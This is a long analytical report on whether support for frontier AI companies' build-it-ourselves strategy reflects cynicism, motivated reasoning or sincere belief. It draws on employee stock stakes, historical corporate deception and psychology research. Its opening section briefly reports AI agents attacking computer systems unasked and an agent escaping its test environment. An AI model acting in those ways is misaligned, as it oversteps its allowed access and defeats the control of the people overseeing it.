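# Why leaders and staff of AI companies support their firm's strategy: cynicism, motivated reasoning and sincere belief

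## The question and the possible explanations

The few companies that build the most capable general AI systems are known in the field as frontier AI companies. They include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, and most lists add Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The heads of several of these companies say publicly that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, yet they continue to build it. They and many of their staff defend this as the best course open to them. Some outsiders think this defence is a sales pitch. Others think the speakers believe it, but that much of their conviction comes from money, status and loyalty. A well-informed person with nothing to gain might also reach the same view.

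In this report, "the strategy" means a company building the most advanced AI itself, on the grounds that others would otherwise build it less safely or use it worse. Most of the public evidence about why people support the strategy concerns Anthropic and OpenAI. There is much less evidence about Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and conclusions about the first two companies may not apply to the others.

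### The strategy in its defenders' words

On 30 November 2026 the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI each published a defence of continuing to develop AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that safe AI is possible. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to think safe AI was not possible.

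None of this explains why Anthropic in particular should build AI. The worry about authoritarian states supports having some company in a democracy at the front, and the benefits would be much the same whichever company delivered them. Amodei fills the gap with an argument he calls the "Race to the Top". He argues that the risk depends on how developers train and test their models and whether they hold them back when something looks wrong, and he rejects the picture of a fixed risk set by "grim cosmic dice". On this view, a careful company can make its own models safer. It can also influence its rivals, because they can adopt the safety methods it publishes and because they compete with it for staff. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join, and he reports that those companies then take much more interest in the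 practice. He concludes that the total risk to the world is lower with such a company than without it.

Amodei denies that the strategy means rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds the unsafe kind. But he concedes that, while the leading company has more influence over others, "being ahead also accelerates the field". The case for the strategy therefore depends on whether the company's example reduces risk more than the added speed increases it, and nobody has measured either effect. Amodei thinks Anthropic's record validates the choice. Without such measurements, people's wishes can easily sway their judgement for or against the strategy.

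Two months earlier, Amodei (2026) had described the same position in *We Must Pace the Frontier* as a "middle way" between building too fast and not building at all. Not building, he argued, would forgo the benefits or leave AI to authoritarian powers. The essay was mainly a call to slow down. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and that a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the whole internet. Landymore (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that in November Amodei delayed the start of training for Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks.

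OpenAI's statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, makes a similar argument. Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, write that it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI", and point to scientific discovery, medical treatments and defence against cyberattack. They argue that competition between companies gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power, and that countries have a growing stake in having the most capable systems. They also want AI companies to agree on limits to how far superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, may surpass people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control. They say OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models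 in September, after an agent escaped its test environment, and that the pause put the company at a real competitive disadvantage. They therefore call for shared rules, so that cautious companies do not fall behind. Constantin points out that they do not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would follow a breach.

Here too, the general reasons are not specific to OpenAI. Competition and national security are arguments for having several strong developers, but OpenAI need not be one of them. In its June 2026 policy agenda, OpenAI states its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity" (OpenAI, 2026), and an organisation could pursue that aim without building such a system.

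### Three claims that come apart

A supporter of the firm's strategy may or may not believe each of three things: that AI is dangerous, that it will be profitable, and that this firm should build it. Arguments about sincerity fail when people treat evidence about one of these beliefs as evidence about another.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) describes both the danger of AI and the profit in it. He writes that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power", with no assurance that its institutions are mature enough to use it. Axios' summary of the essay, *Behind the Curtain*, highlights his fear of a biological attack that could cause millions of casualties. It also quotes him on the money to be made, "literally trillions of dollars per year", which he calls "the trap" because a prize that large makes restraint so hard. He lists AI companies among the risks too.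 Someone could hold all these views and think that nobody should build the technology, or that only governments should, so the belief that Anthropic should build it does not follow from them alone.

Claims about a company's commercial expectations, its leaders' fear of AI and their belief in its strategy need different kinds of evidence. A company that commits hundreds of billions of dollars to computing power, as Anthropic has, must expect to sell a great deal of AI, but that commitment is not evidence of whether its leaders fear the product. Amodei has worked on AI risk since 2016, well before Anthropic existed, which is decent evidence that he believes AI is dangerous. It is weak evidence that he believes in the firm's strategy, since many people who share his fear reach the opposite conclusion about what to do. Critics tend to argue that a man growing so rich cannot really think AI is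 dangerous, and defenders that a man who has warned about it for ten years must be sincere about his company's strategy, but neither conclusion follows from the evidence given.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the media scholar Dave Karpf (2026) is willing to suppose that Amodei's concern is genuine. He then observes that Anthropic is winning the race its chief executive deplores, and that it was preparing to sell shares on the promise of a $30 trillion market. He objects to letting Amodei, or the industry, decide how fast to go, and someone who accepts all of the warnings could still make that objection.

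The separation also shows where to look for bias. A leader with a large stake in an AI company has no great need to deny that AI is dangerous. A fair amount of danger even helps the company's case, because it makes a careful builder seem necessary. The conclusions that serve the leader's interests are narrower: that safe AI is possible, that others will build AI anyway, and that this company's presence makes things better on balance. Loud warnings about AI are therefore poor evidence that the stake hasn't biased a leader's judgement.

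### The size of the stake

A person's stake is whatever they gain if others accept the strategy. It includes status, friendships and self-respect as well as shares and salary, though figures exist only for the shares and salary.

Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, at $83 each. At that price its staff held an estimated $232 billion, or about $44 million for each of 5,300 employees, according to *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee* (Fore, 2026). Figures from the company's stock-market filing, reported in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026), give a similar result. Employees held around 1.8 billion options to buy shares at an average of $2.91, worth about $144 billion after subtracting the purchase price, and over 1.1 billion other share awards, worth about $91 billion. Together these also come to roughly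 $44 million per employee. Each $1 change in the share price changes the average holding by about $550,000. The shares closed at around $105 on the day Amodei's November essay appeared, according to *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies* (Fore, 2026), which would put the average near $56 million.

That average is a mean, and early hires pull it far above what a typical employee has. The best estimates of the spread come from Hill, an investment firm that follows private companies. Cameron cites Hill's estimates that nearly every employee held more than $1 million and up to 2,800 held more than $10 million. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Turns Over 5,000 Employees Into Millionaires* reports 5,100 millionaires. If 2,800 of 5,300 people are above $10 million, the median is close to $10 million, less than a quarter of the mean. Hill also counted 598 employees, not including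 the founders, with at least $100 million each. *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A* (Fore, 2026) takes this figure from Reuters. This group is about one employee in nine and must hold at least a quarter of the total. CNBC's count for the group was lower, at least 400. All these numbers come from models and press reports, so the overall shape of the distribution is more reliable than any single count.

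The size of an employee's stake depends heavily on when they joined. Staff hired in 2023 held nine-figure sums, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Every anthropic employee will be a millionaire after trillion-dollar IPO*. Employees also could not sell all their stock right away and then judge the company's strategy without a financial interest in it. They could sell up to 10% on the first day of trading and another 35% after the company reported its 2026 earnings, which left more than half of a typical holding dependent on the share price for longer. Anthropic's recruiters seem to see the problem, since they have begun asking candidates what they would do if the stock fell to zero, according to Fore (2026) in *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*.

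The seven founders each held about $19.9 billion in equity at the offer price. They have pledged to give away 80% of it, which would leave each with nearly $4 billion. The pledge weakens personal consumption as a motive, but it weakens the other motives less. A founder who plans to give away $16 billion still gains influence from having it to give, and may come to see the company's success as a good cause in itself.

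The closest public figures for OpenAI are older and measure different things. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that the company's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year. That is one year's pay, while the Anthropic figure is a holding built up over several years, so the two figures do not show that OpenAI's staff have less at stake. Reuters reported that current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025, in a deal that valued the company at $500 billion. Altman told a US Senate hearing in May 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, so any large stake he had then was in his position and reputation. Employees of Google DeepMind and Meta hold stock in groups that earn most of their money from advertising, so a change of course on frontier AI would affect their wealth less directly.

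### Two questions to ask of any supporter

Figures like these show that supporters have a motive, but not that it affected what they say or believe. To learn more, one has to ask whether each supporter believes what they say, and whether they would believe it without the stake.

| Do they believe it? | Would they believe it without the stake? | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No | Makes no difference | Cynicism |
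| Yes | No | Motivated belief |
| Yes | Yes | Unmotivated belief |

Cynicism is giving reasons for the strategy that one does not believe. The other two explanations both involve sincere belief, which means that a person holds the view they state, however they came to hold it. Evidence that a chief executive is sincere therefore rules out cynicism but does not settle the more interesting question of how they came to believe in the strategy. Motivated belief comes from motivated reasoning, in which a person weighs evidence in a way that favours the conclusion they want, usually without noticing. This reasoning does not require dishonesty, and psychologists can produce it in the laboratory in people who are trying to be fair.

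Whether someone would hold the same view without a stake in it is hard to know, partly because that version of the person does not exist. For example, if an engineer joined Anthropic in 2021 because she already accepted its argument, money that arrived later cannot have caused her to adopt the view. It may still explain why she holds it in 2026, if she met good objections in the meantime and dismissed them. By then she also has five years of work and most of her friendships invested in the argument being right. But she can have good reasons as well as a large stake, and if the reasons alone would have been enough to sustain her belief, it counts as unmotivated even though she is rich.

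Belief also comes in degrees. Someone might put the chance that the strategy helps at 60%, when without a stake in the company they would have said 45%, and that difference is enough to move them from opposing the company to working for it. Someone else might privately say 60% but speak in public as if it were 95%, cynically overstating a sincere belief. The explanation can also differ between the three claims. The same person might have an unmotivated belief in the danger, come to believe in the firm's role through motivated reasoning, and be rather cynical when talking to investors about the profits.

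Self-deception fits the table less neatly. It is a form of motivated belief in which a person has noticed unwelcome evidence and avoids thinking about it. Philosophers dispute whether such a person still knows the truth at some level. If they do, self-deception is close to cynicism, except that the speaker is deceiving themselves rather than others.

Half-belief is assenting to a claim without expecting it to come true or acting as if it will. A researcher might agree that AI could end civilisation within ten years but not change any plans because of it. Neither yes nor no fully answers whether such a researcher believes the claim. Paying into a pension doesn't prove half-belief, since a person who gives catastrophe a 20% chance should still save for old age.

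The table does not cover indifference. Many people at a large company may have no view on whether it should exist. They like the work or the pay, and when someone asks, they repeat the company's usual reasons, as they might on any other subject. They are neither lying nor biased, because they have not weighed the question or formed a belief about it.

Two processes can lead to these states within a company. In self-persuasion, people come to believe a case because they have had to argue for it, which can turn a cynic into a sincere believer. In selection, the group's views differ from the public's because of who joins, who gets hired and who leaves, so a company could fill up with supporters without changing anyone's mind.

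### Clifford's shipowner

The standard example of a belief that is sincere and still blameworthy comes from *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), an essay by the English mathematician and philosopher W. K. Clifford. A shipowner is about to send a ship full of emigrants to sea. He knows that the ship is old, was not very well built, and has often needed repairs, and people have suggested that it may not be seaworthy. These doubts make him unhappy, and he considers having the ship overhauled, which would cost him a lot of money.

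Then he talks himself out of his doubts. He tells himself that the ship has survived many voyages and storms and will survive this one too, that Providence will protect families who are leaving home in search of a better life, and that it would be ungenerous to suspect the builders and contractors. He comes to believe, sincerely and comfortably, that the ship is safe. He watches it leave without worry, and collects the insurance money when it sinks in mid-ocean.

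Clifford holds that the shipowner is guilty of those deaths and that his sincerity does not excuse him, because he "had no right to believe on such evidence as was before him". He had formed his belief by stifling his doubts instead of investigating. Clifford then supposes that the ship was sound after all and made the crossing safely, that time and many times after. He says the owner would be just as guilty, but would not have been found out. His guilt depends on how he came by his belief, not on whether it turned out to be true.

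In the terms above, the shipowner is a motivated believer, and also a self-deceiver, because he was aware of his doubts and worked to get rid of them. He is not a cynic, because if someone had questioned him when the ship sailed, he would have vouched for it in good faith.

Unlike Clifford's shipowner, who kept his doubts to himself and stayed on shore, leaders of AI companies publish their doubts at length and would be exposed to a disaster themselves, which gives them a strong reason to want the truth about the risk. But publishing doubts about AI in general is not the same as examining whether their own company makes matters worse, which is the doubt that would be hardest to act on. The shipowner could also have settled his question by paying for an inspection, while no comparable test can show whether the world is safer with Anthropic in it. Clifford's rule that it is always wrong to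 believe on insufficient evidence would count equally against a confident yes or a confident no to that question.

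## The cynical explanation: saying what one does not believe

Clifford's shipowner sincerely believed his ship was safe, but a cynical owner would have known that the hull was rotten and sold the tickets anyway. People who call a company cynical usually make a similar accusation, which has four parts. Someone at the company knows the truth, the company tells the public something else, and it gains when the public believes it. The company also keeps what it knows separate enough from its public statements that few outsiders can compare the two.

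Outsiders can rarely prove cynicism while it is going on, because it depends on what the speaker privately believes. Much of the proof against the tobacco companies and Exxon came from the companies' own files, decades later.

### Tobacco and Exxon

In 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R. J. Reynolds, surveyed the research on smoking and lung cancer for his employer and concluded that the clinical studies tended to confirm a link. That December the heads of the big American cigarette companies met in New York to plan a response to new studies that had found such a link. The next month they placed an advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in more than 400 newspapers, in which they said there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer. A decade later the chief lawyer of Brown & Williamson wrote in a memo that the company was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive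 drug". Yet in 1994 seven chief executives still told a congressional committee, under oath, that they believed nicotine was not addictive.

Leaks and lawsuits then made the tobacco companies' internal files public, and in 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the companies had deceived the public about smoking for about fifty years. The Justice Department had considered charging the seven executives with perjury but did not. They had testified about what they believed, and even with millions of pages of company documents, it is hard to show that a particular person did not believe what he said.

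The website Skeptical Science compares the oil company Exxon's conduct on climate change with that of the tobacco industry, citing *Merchants of Doubt*, a history by Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway. Researchers have measured the gap between what Exxon knew and what it said publicly. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Rahmstorf, Supran and Oreskes, 2023) compared the warming that the company's scientists had forecast since the 1970s with the warming that followed. Most of the forecasts were accurate, and they were at least as good as those of university and government scientists. In the full paper in *Science*, Supran (2023) and the same colleagues found that 63% to 83% of the projections were accurate and that the average forecast was about 0.2°C of warming per decade. The company's scientists had also correctly rejected the idea of a coming ice age and predicted when human-caused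 warming would become detectable.

Supran said in *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew* (2023), a press release from the German climate institute PIK, that in public the company exaggerated the uncertainties, criticised climate models and feigned ignorance about when warming would be measurable. An earlier study, *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)* (Supran and Oreskes, 2017), sorted 187 of the company's documents by whether the writers accepted that warming is real and human-caused. They did so in 83% of the peer-reviewed papers and 80% of the internal documents, but in only 12% of the "advertorials", essay-like advertisements that the company bought in *The New York Times*. In 81% of the advertorials they expressed doubt. Vijay Swarup of ExxonMobil disputed the study in a published comment, and Supran and Oreskes responded in *Reply to Comment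 on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'* (2020).

The figure for peer-reviewed papers shows that Exxon did not need much secrecy. Its scientists published a good deal of what they knew, and the company could expect few newspaper readers to read the journals. The scientists were also mostly not the people who wrote the advertisements. Exxon and Mobil did not merge until 1999, so some of the earlier papers and advertisements came from different companies. So a company can act cynically even when few of its people are cynics. Scientists report what they find, publicists write what the lawyers will approve, and executives who would rather not know avoid asking. A discrepancy between two sets of documents is good evidence against the company, but weaker evidence about what any one person in it believed.

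### The charges against AI companies

AI companies publicly warn of danger, unlike the cigarette makers and Exxon, which denied a danger they knew about. A cynic at an AI company would therefore have to believe privately that the danger is small. The blogger Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, distinguishes three motives that critics attribute to companies that issue such warnings: advertising their product, distracting from the harm it already does, and winning rules that keep out competitors.

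Critics say that warnings about AI work as advertising because they imply that the product is powerful. A system that could outwit humanity could presumably also do routine office work. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist at the Distributed AI Research Institute, argue along these lines in *The AI Con* (2025), where they say that predictions of doom and of abundance both exaggerate what the software can do. They have a professional stake in this view, because they became known partly for arguing that language models are much less than their makers claim, and they would lose standing if the models turned out to be as capable as the warnings imply.

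Bender and Hanna also made the distraction charge in a 2023 *Scientific American* essay. According to the magazine's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, critics say that a preoccupation with speculative disasters draws discussion, research and regulation away from discrimination, privacy and labour rights. Some of those critics study these problems for a living and compete with work on extinction risk for funding and attention. In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested for this effect in survey experiments with about 10,800 people and found that reading about existential risk did not make people less concerned about AI's immediate harms. The experiments could not show what companies intend or how legislators divide their time, but a company has little reason to frighten ordinary readers as a distraction if doing so does not work.

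The third charge is regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own benefit. If AI is very dangerous, a government may trust only a few large, well-connected companies with it. The investor Marc Andreessen made this argument in a 2023 essay, using an old story about Prohibition in the United States. In the story, Baptists wanted to ban alcohol because they thought it wicked, and bootleggers because the ban would make them rich. Andreessen cast AI chief executives who ask for regulation as the bootleggers. His own firm backs AI start-ups, and he sat on the board of Meta, which was then giving its models away and stood to lose from rules against that.

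David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House adviser on AI, wrote in October 2025 that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". His firm invests in technology start-ups. Bill Gurley raised the same worry about AI in a 2023 talk on how established companies use regulation, and his long-time firm, Benchmark, also invests in start-ups. Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, a newsletter article from late 2024, also names the politicians Ted Cruz and JD Vance, who have advanced versions of the conspiracy story, and Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who then worked for Meta. LeCun now runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

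Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has had the most public quarrel with Anthropic. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports that Amodei linked Huang to the suggestion that Amodei thinks only he can build AI safely and so wants to control the industry, and called it an "outrageous lie". Nvidia then accused him of "lobbying for regulatory capture against open source". Anthropic had earlier said that Amodei never claimed only Anthropic could build safe AI, and that he had called for a national transparency standard that would apply to Anthropic too. Nvidia makes its money by selling chips to as many AI developers as possible, and Anthropic has campaigned for limits on chip exports.

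TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that when American AI chiefs called for a slowdown in September 2026, China made a version of the same charge, calling it a "Cold War tactic". China has AI companies of its own that a slowdown on American terms could hold back.

Most of those who allege regulatory capture would gain from lighter rules, much as Anthropic might gain from stricter ones. These interests don't refute the allegation or Anthropic's warnings, but the critics' stake is a reason to check their allegation against evidence from people with less to gain either way.

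### Are unaffiliated experts as worried?

Alexander thinks all three stories are "clearly false". He argues that experts without ties to the big companies are just as concerned, that the leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb".

His main evidence for the first premise is a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. According to Alexander, more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity or permanently strip it of power, and 72% wanted safety research to be given higher priority.

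AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley with links to the AI safety community, runs the survey. It had put almost identical questions to 2,778 researchers a year earlier. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports that between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. The median answer was 5% on most versions of the question and 10% on one, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

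Frightened researchers may have been more likely to answer such a survey. The organisers wrote to about 20,000 authors in 2023, and 15% replied. But the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", the organisers paid people to take part, and about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. The median was also 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so campaigners can't have produced the result by replying in large numbers. However, someone who has barely considered a question and answers "5%" may just be choosing a small round number, and AI Impacts describes the forecasts as rough estimates.

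Another survey seems at first to contradict this one. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) analysed 4,260 responses from the summer of 2024, about three-quarters of them from researchers at universities and research organisations. When asked what one thing most worried them about AI, only 3% named existential risk. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 11%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed or matched its risks, and only 9% thought the risks were greater, compared with 28% in a separate survey of the British public.

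O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking researchers for the probability of extinction treats them as forecasters and hides how varied their concerns are. AI Impacts replies that its own methods were better, and it has a point about the response rate. O'Donovan and colleagues report a rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the questionnaire, and their final analysis covers about 4% of the people they invited. Still, the two results are compatible. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 10%, name misinformation as the greatest worry because it is already happening, and expect AI to do more good than harm. Many researchers, then, take the danger of extinction seriously when asked about it, but few think of it first.

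A smaller survey also fits this reading. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 78% of the AI experts surveyed agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The least concerned were also the least familiar with the basic ideas of AI safety. Learning the arguments may have persuaded the others, or people who were already worried may have been more likely to learn them.

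None of this quite establishes that outsiders are "just as concerned". AI Impacts found a median estimate of at least 5% among both industry and academic researchers in 2023, but "industry" includes far more than the frontier companies. Company leaders' estimates can be much higher. At an Axios event in September 2025, Amodei put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, though that could mean something short of extinction. Still, the worry is common among people who have no product to sell, which is enough for Alexander's argument against the cynical explanation.

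He also names individuals. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the field's highest award with LeCun, both began warning publicly about AI in 2023. Alexander says that neither was affiliated with a major AI company, but this overstates Hinton's independence, since he had only just left Google. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found a non-profit. According to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, he now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Other former employees gave up or risked a great deal of equity when they left to warn of the dangers.

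Even so, worry among independent people shows that a warning is credible, but a company could cynically repeat a warning that others make sincerely. A cigarette executive who privately doubted that smoking causes cancer, but said it did to please a jury, would have been cynical even though the claim was true. Alexander needs his other two premises to show that the AI leaders themselves believe in the danger.

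### Early warnings and foolish plots

The leaders' early statements are stronger evidence here. Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligence in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and while he worked outside the technology industry. He had no AI product to advertise and no rivals to shut out. A critic who favors the cynical explanation would have to argue that he believed the warnings then, later stopped believing them, and kept repeating them because they had become useful. That is possible, but the critic would need evidence of the change.

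The early warnings also help show whether leaders gave graver warnings when it was profitable to do so. Obsolete found the reverse up to late 2024. Altman played down extinction as OpenAI came closer to making a profit, and Amodei, whom the article treats as the most sincerely worried of the leaders apart from Elon Musk, put more stress on the benefits as Anthropic grew. In 2026 both men's warnings became much graver, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. A critic could cite that timing as evidence of cynicism, but AI had also become far more capable, so a sincere leader might have changed tone at the same time.

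The behaviour of other technology companies is good evidence that a plot to sell AI by talking of extinction would be foolish. If such talk helped to sell AI, the companies with most to sell ought to encourage it. But when Obsolete collected statements by the heads of the largest technology firms, nearly all of them had dismissed the danger or avoided the subject. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving soon. Huang compared AI with a microwave oven. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta evidently thought that frightening people about AI was bad for business. In 2014 he reportedly invited Musk to a meeting to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because he feared that lawmakers would come to see companies like Facebook as a danger to the world.

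The companies that do warn about AI also say different things. In May 2026 one of Anthropic's founders spoke of a "real possibility" that AI would displace human labour on a very large scale. In the same week Altman said he was "delighted to be wrong" about his earlier forecasts of job losses, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse*. The disagreement was about jobs, not extinction, but it makes an industry-wide plot to sell fear less plausible.

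The premise is weaker when the charge is aimed at one company, because warnings that are bad for the industry may be good for a firm known for its caution. Such a firm can use them to recruit staff and reassure customers, and it may already do most of what a new law would require. The capture charge should therefore be checked against how companies respond to proposed laws. Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have imposed binding safety duties on developers. Anthropic asked for changes and then gave the amended bill lukewarm support. The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it would have spared most start-ups, which a company trying to keep them out would not want. It could still have burdened a competitor about to become large, and makers of open models feared liability for what others did with their work.

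The slowdown that many in the industry now want is harder to judge. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. Such tools would restrain the signatories' own employers first, because those companies are at the frontier, but they might also keep those companies in the lead.

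### What the reply leaves open

Andreessen distinguishes Baptists, who sincerely believe in regulation, from bootleggers, who profit from it, but the same person can be both. Someone who truly fears AI may also notice that a certain rule would hurt a competitor, and press for that rule first. Neither motive rules out the other, so showing that the fear is real does not answer the charge of regulatory capture. That charge depends on who would gain from the proposed rule and whether the danger justifies it, not on what the proposer believes. Warnings about AI can likewise impress customers whether or not the speaker intended them to.

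Alexander's argument is also about the danger of AI, which is a separate matter from the strategy. Jacob Coxon, a researcher and one of Alexander's own witnesses, left Anthropic in September 2026 because he thought the company was "gambling with our lives". His case is strong evidence that people inside Anthropic believe in the danger, but he rejects the conclusion the company draws from it. Many other researchers seem to agree with him. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Supporters of the strategy can't cite these researchers as authorities on the danger and then ignore what they recommend, although someone who favours a general slowdown might still want a careful company at the front until one comes.

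A cynic about the strategy would therefore be quite different from the one Bender, Sacks and Huang describe. An example would be an executive who sincerely fears AI and privately thinks that one more company makes the race worse, but tells recruits that it makes the world safer. Everything in Alexander's reply could be true of this person. The executive could have been giving warnings since 2013, thousands of independent researchers would share the fear, and talk of extinction would be just as bad for business.

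However, the executive would have less to hide than Exxon did. Exxon's managers had their own scientists' forecasts, in degrees per decade, and had to avoid mentioning them in public. No one at Anthropic or OpenAI has a comparable estimate of how much the company raises or lowers the total risk. An executive who wants to believe that the company lowers it can probably do so easily, and has little need to lie.

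## How a stake bends honest judgment

People who want to believe that a company makes the world safer still need grounds for believing it. People reach the conclusions they want "only to the extent that reason permits", as Kunda (1990) put it in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, a review of the psychological evidence. They look for a justification that would persuade a neutral observer, and if they can't find one they give up the conclusion. But their wish biases the search by affecting which facts come to mind and how hard they check them. Each step feels like ordinary thinking, so they don't notice the bias.

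### From a wish to a belief

People considering a large question already remember much of the evidence they will use, so they usually start by searching their memory. Kunda and two colleagues led some students to see introversion as desirable and others to see extraversion that way, then asked them for memories that bore on their own personality. Students in the first group recalled introverted episodes sooner and recalled more of them. In a similar experiment, students' views of themselves shifted toward the trait the researchers had praised, but whichever trait that was, extraverts still rated themselves as much more extraverted than introverts did.

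People are also selective about outside facts. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) describes a field study of pay talks between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Negotiators listed the districts they thought comparable to their own, and each side tended to pick districts whose salaries suited its case. Strikes were more common where the two lists differed more. In the MIT economics lecture notes *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, Autor (2006) points out that the negotiators may have answered strategically and that the study was a survey, not an experiment.

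An AI company can end up with one-sided evidence in much the same way. Recruits who turn down Anthropic's rivals and tell them why give Amodei a steady supply of examples of Anthropic's good influence. If a rival rushed a release because of Anthropic, that would be an example of bad influence, but no recruit is likely to report it.

Once people have evidence, they check it harder if they dislike its conclusion. The psychologist Thomas Gilovich wrote that people ask whether they *can* believe a claim they like, so a single supporting fact is enough to accept it, but whether they *must* believe a claim they dislike, so a single flaw is enough to reject it. In a 1979 experiment that Kunda reviews, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies, one finding that it deterred crime and one finding that it did not. Both groups raised sensible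 objections, such as small samples and missing controls, but they were harder on the study they disagreed with. However, after reading only one study, and before the experimenters supplied any criticisms, both groups had moved towards its conclusion, when they could not yet see how to refute it.

People's recollections of their own behavior can also shift to suit their present views. In another experiment, people who had just heard that brushing their teeth was bad for them reported brushing less often in recent weeks than people who had heard it was good. They may have inferred how often they had brushed from their new opinion of brushing, rather than searching their memories selectively.

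A stake can also affect when people stop looking for evidence. Peter Ditto and David Lopez tested this in 1992 by having people wet a strip of paper with saliva, supposedly to check for an enzyme deficiency. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. People who believed an unchanged strip meant they were healthy soon accepted the result. Those who believed it meant they had the deficiency waited longer and were more likely to test themselves again. Waiting and retesting are reasonable responses to a doubtful test, but only the people who thought they had received bad news doubted it.

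Motivation can sometimes improve reasoning. Kunda describes a well-known puzzle about a hit-and-run accident in which most people ignore how common each colour of cab is, although they need that figure to get the answer right. People asked to answer as the cab company's lawyer did use it. Employees of an AI company may likewise have found good arguments for its strategy that nobody else had a reason to look for, but they had less reason to look for good arguments against it.

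### How small biases add up

A simple formula shows what uneven checking does to a belief. It uses odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so that 75% is odds of 3 to 1. The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio (LR), the number of times more probable that evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. A fair judge multiplies the starting odds by the ratio for each item, which is the same as adding logarithms. A biased judge adds the same terms but gives each one a weight, *w*:

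log-odds after = log-odds before + (*w*₁ × log LR₁) + (*w*₂ × log LR₂) + …

The weight is 1 for welcome evidence and less than 1 for unwelcome evidence. Suppose two judges start at even odds on whether a company reduces the risk from AI. They see two items in favour and two against, each of which would multiply or divide the odds by 3 at full weight. The fair judge gives all four items full weight, so they cancel out and the probability stays at 50%. The other judge welcomes the favourable items and gives the unfavourable ones half weight. The two favourable items multiply the odds by 9, but the two unfavourable ones together divide them by only 3, so the odds end up at 3 to 1, or 75%.

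| Items seen, half for and half against | Fair judge | Judge who half-weights unwelcome items |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 50% | 75% |
| 8 | 50% | 90% |
| 16 | 50% | 99% |

The biased judge becomes surer with every balanced batch of evidence, so reading more doesn't help. Someone who has followed the debate for ten years can be further off than a newcomer with the same bias. The biased judge does still respond to criticism. With one item in favour and three against, the fair judge's confidence in the claim falls to 10% and the biased judge's to 37%, so both think it is probably false. Because biased judges sometimes yield to the other side in this way, they will feel open-minded.

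A small bias can be enough to change a decision. Someone with no stake in the strategy might put the chance that it helps at 45%. If a stake led them to give half weight to a single unwelcome piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 against the strategy, they would say 59% instead, and might take the job.

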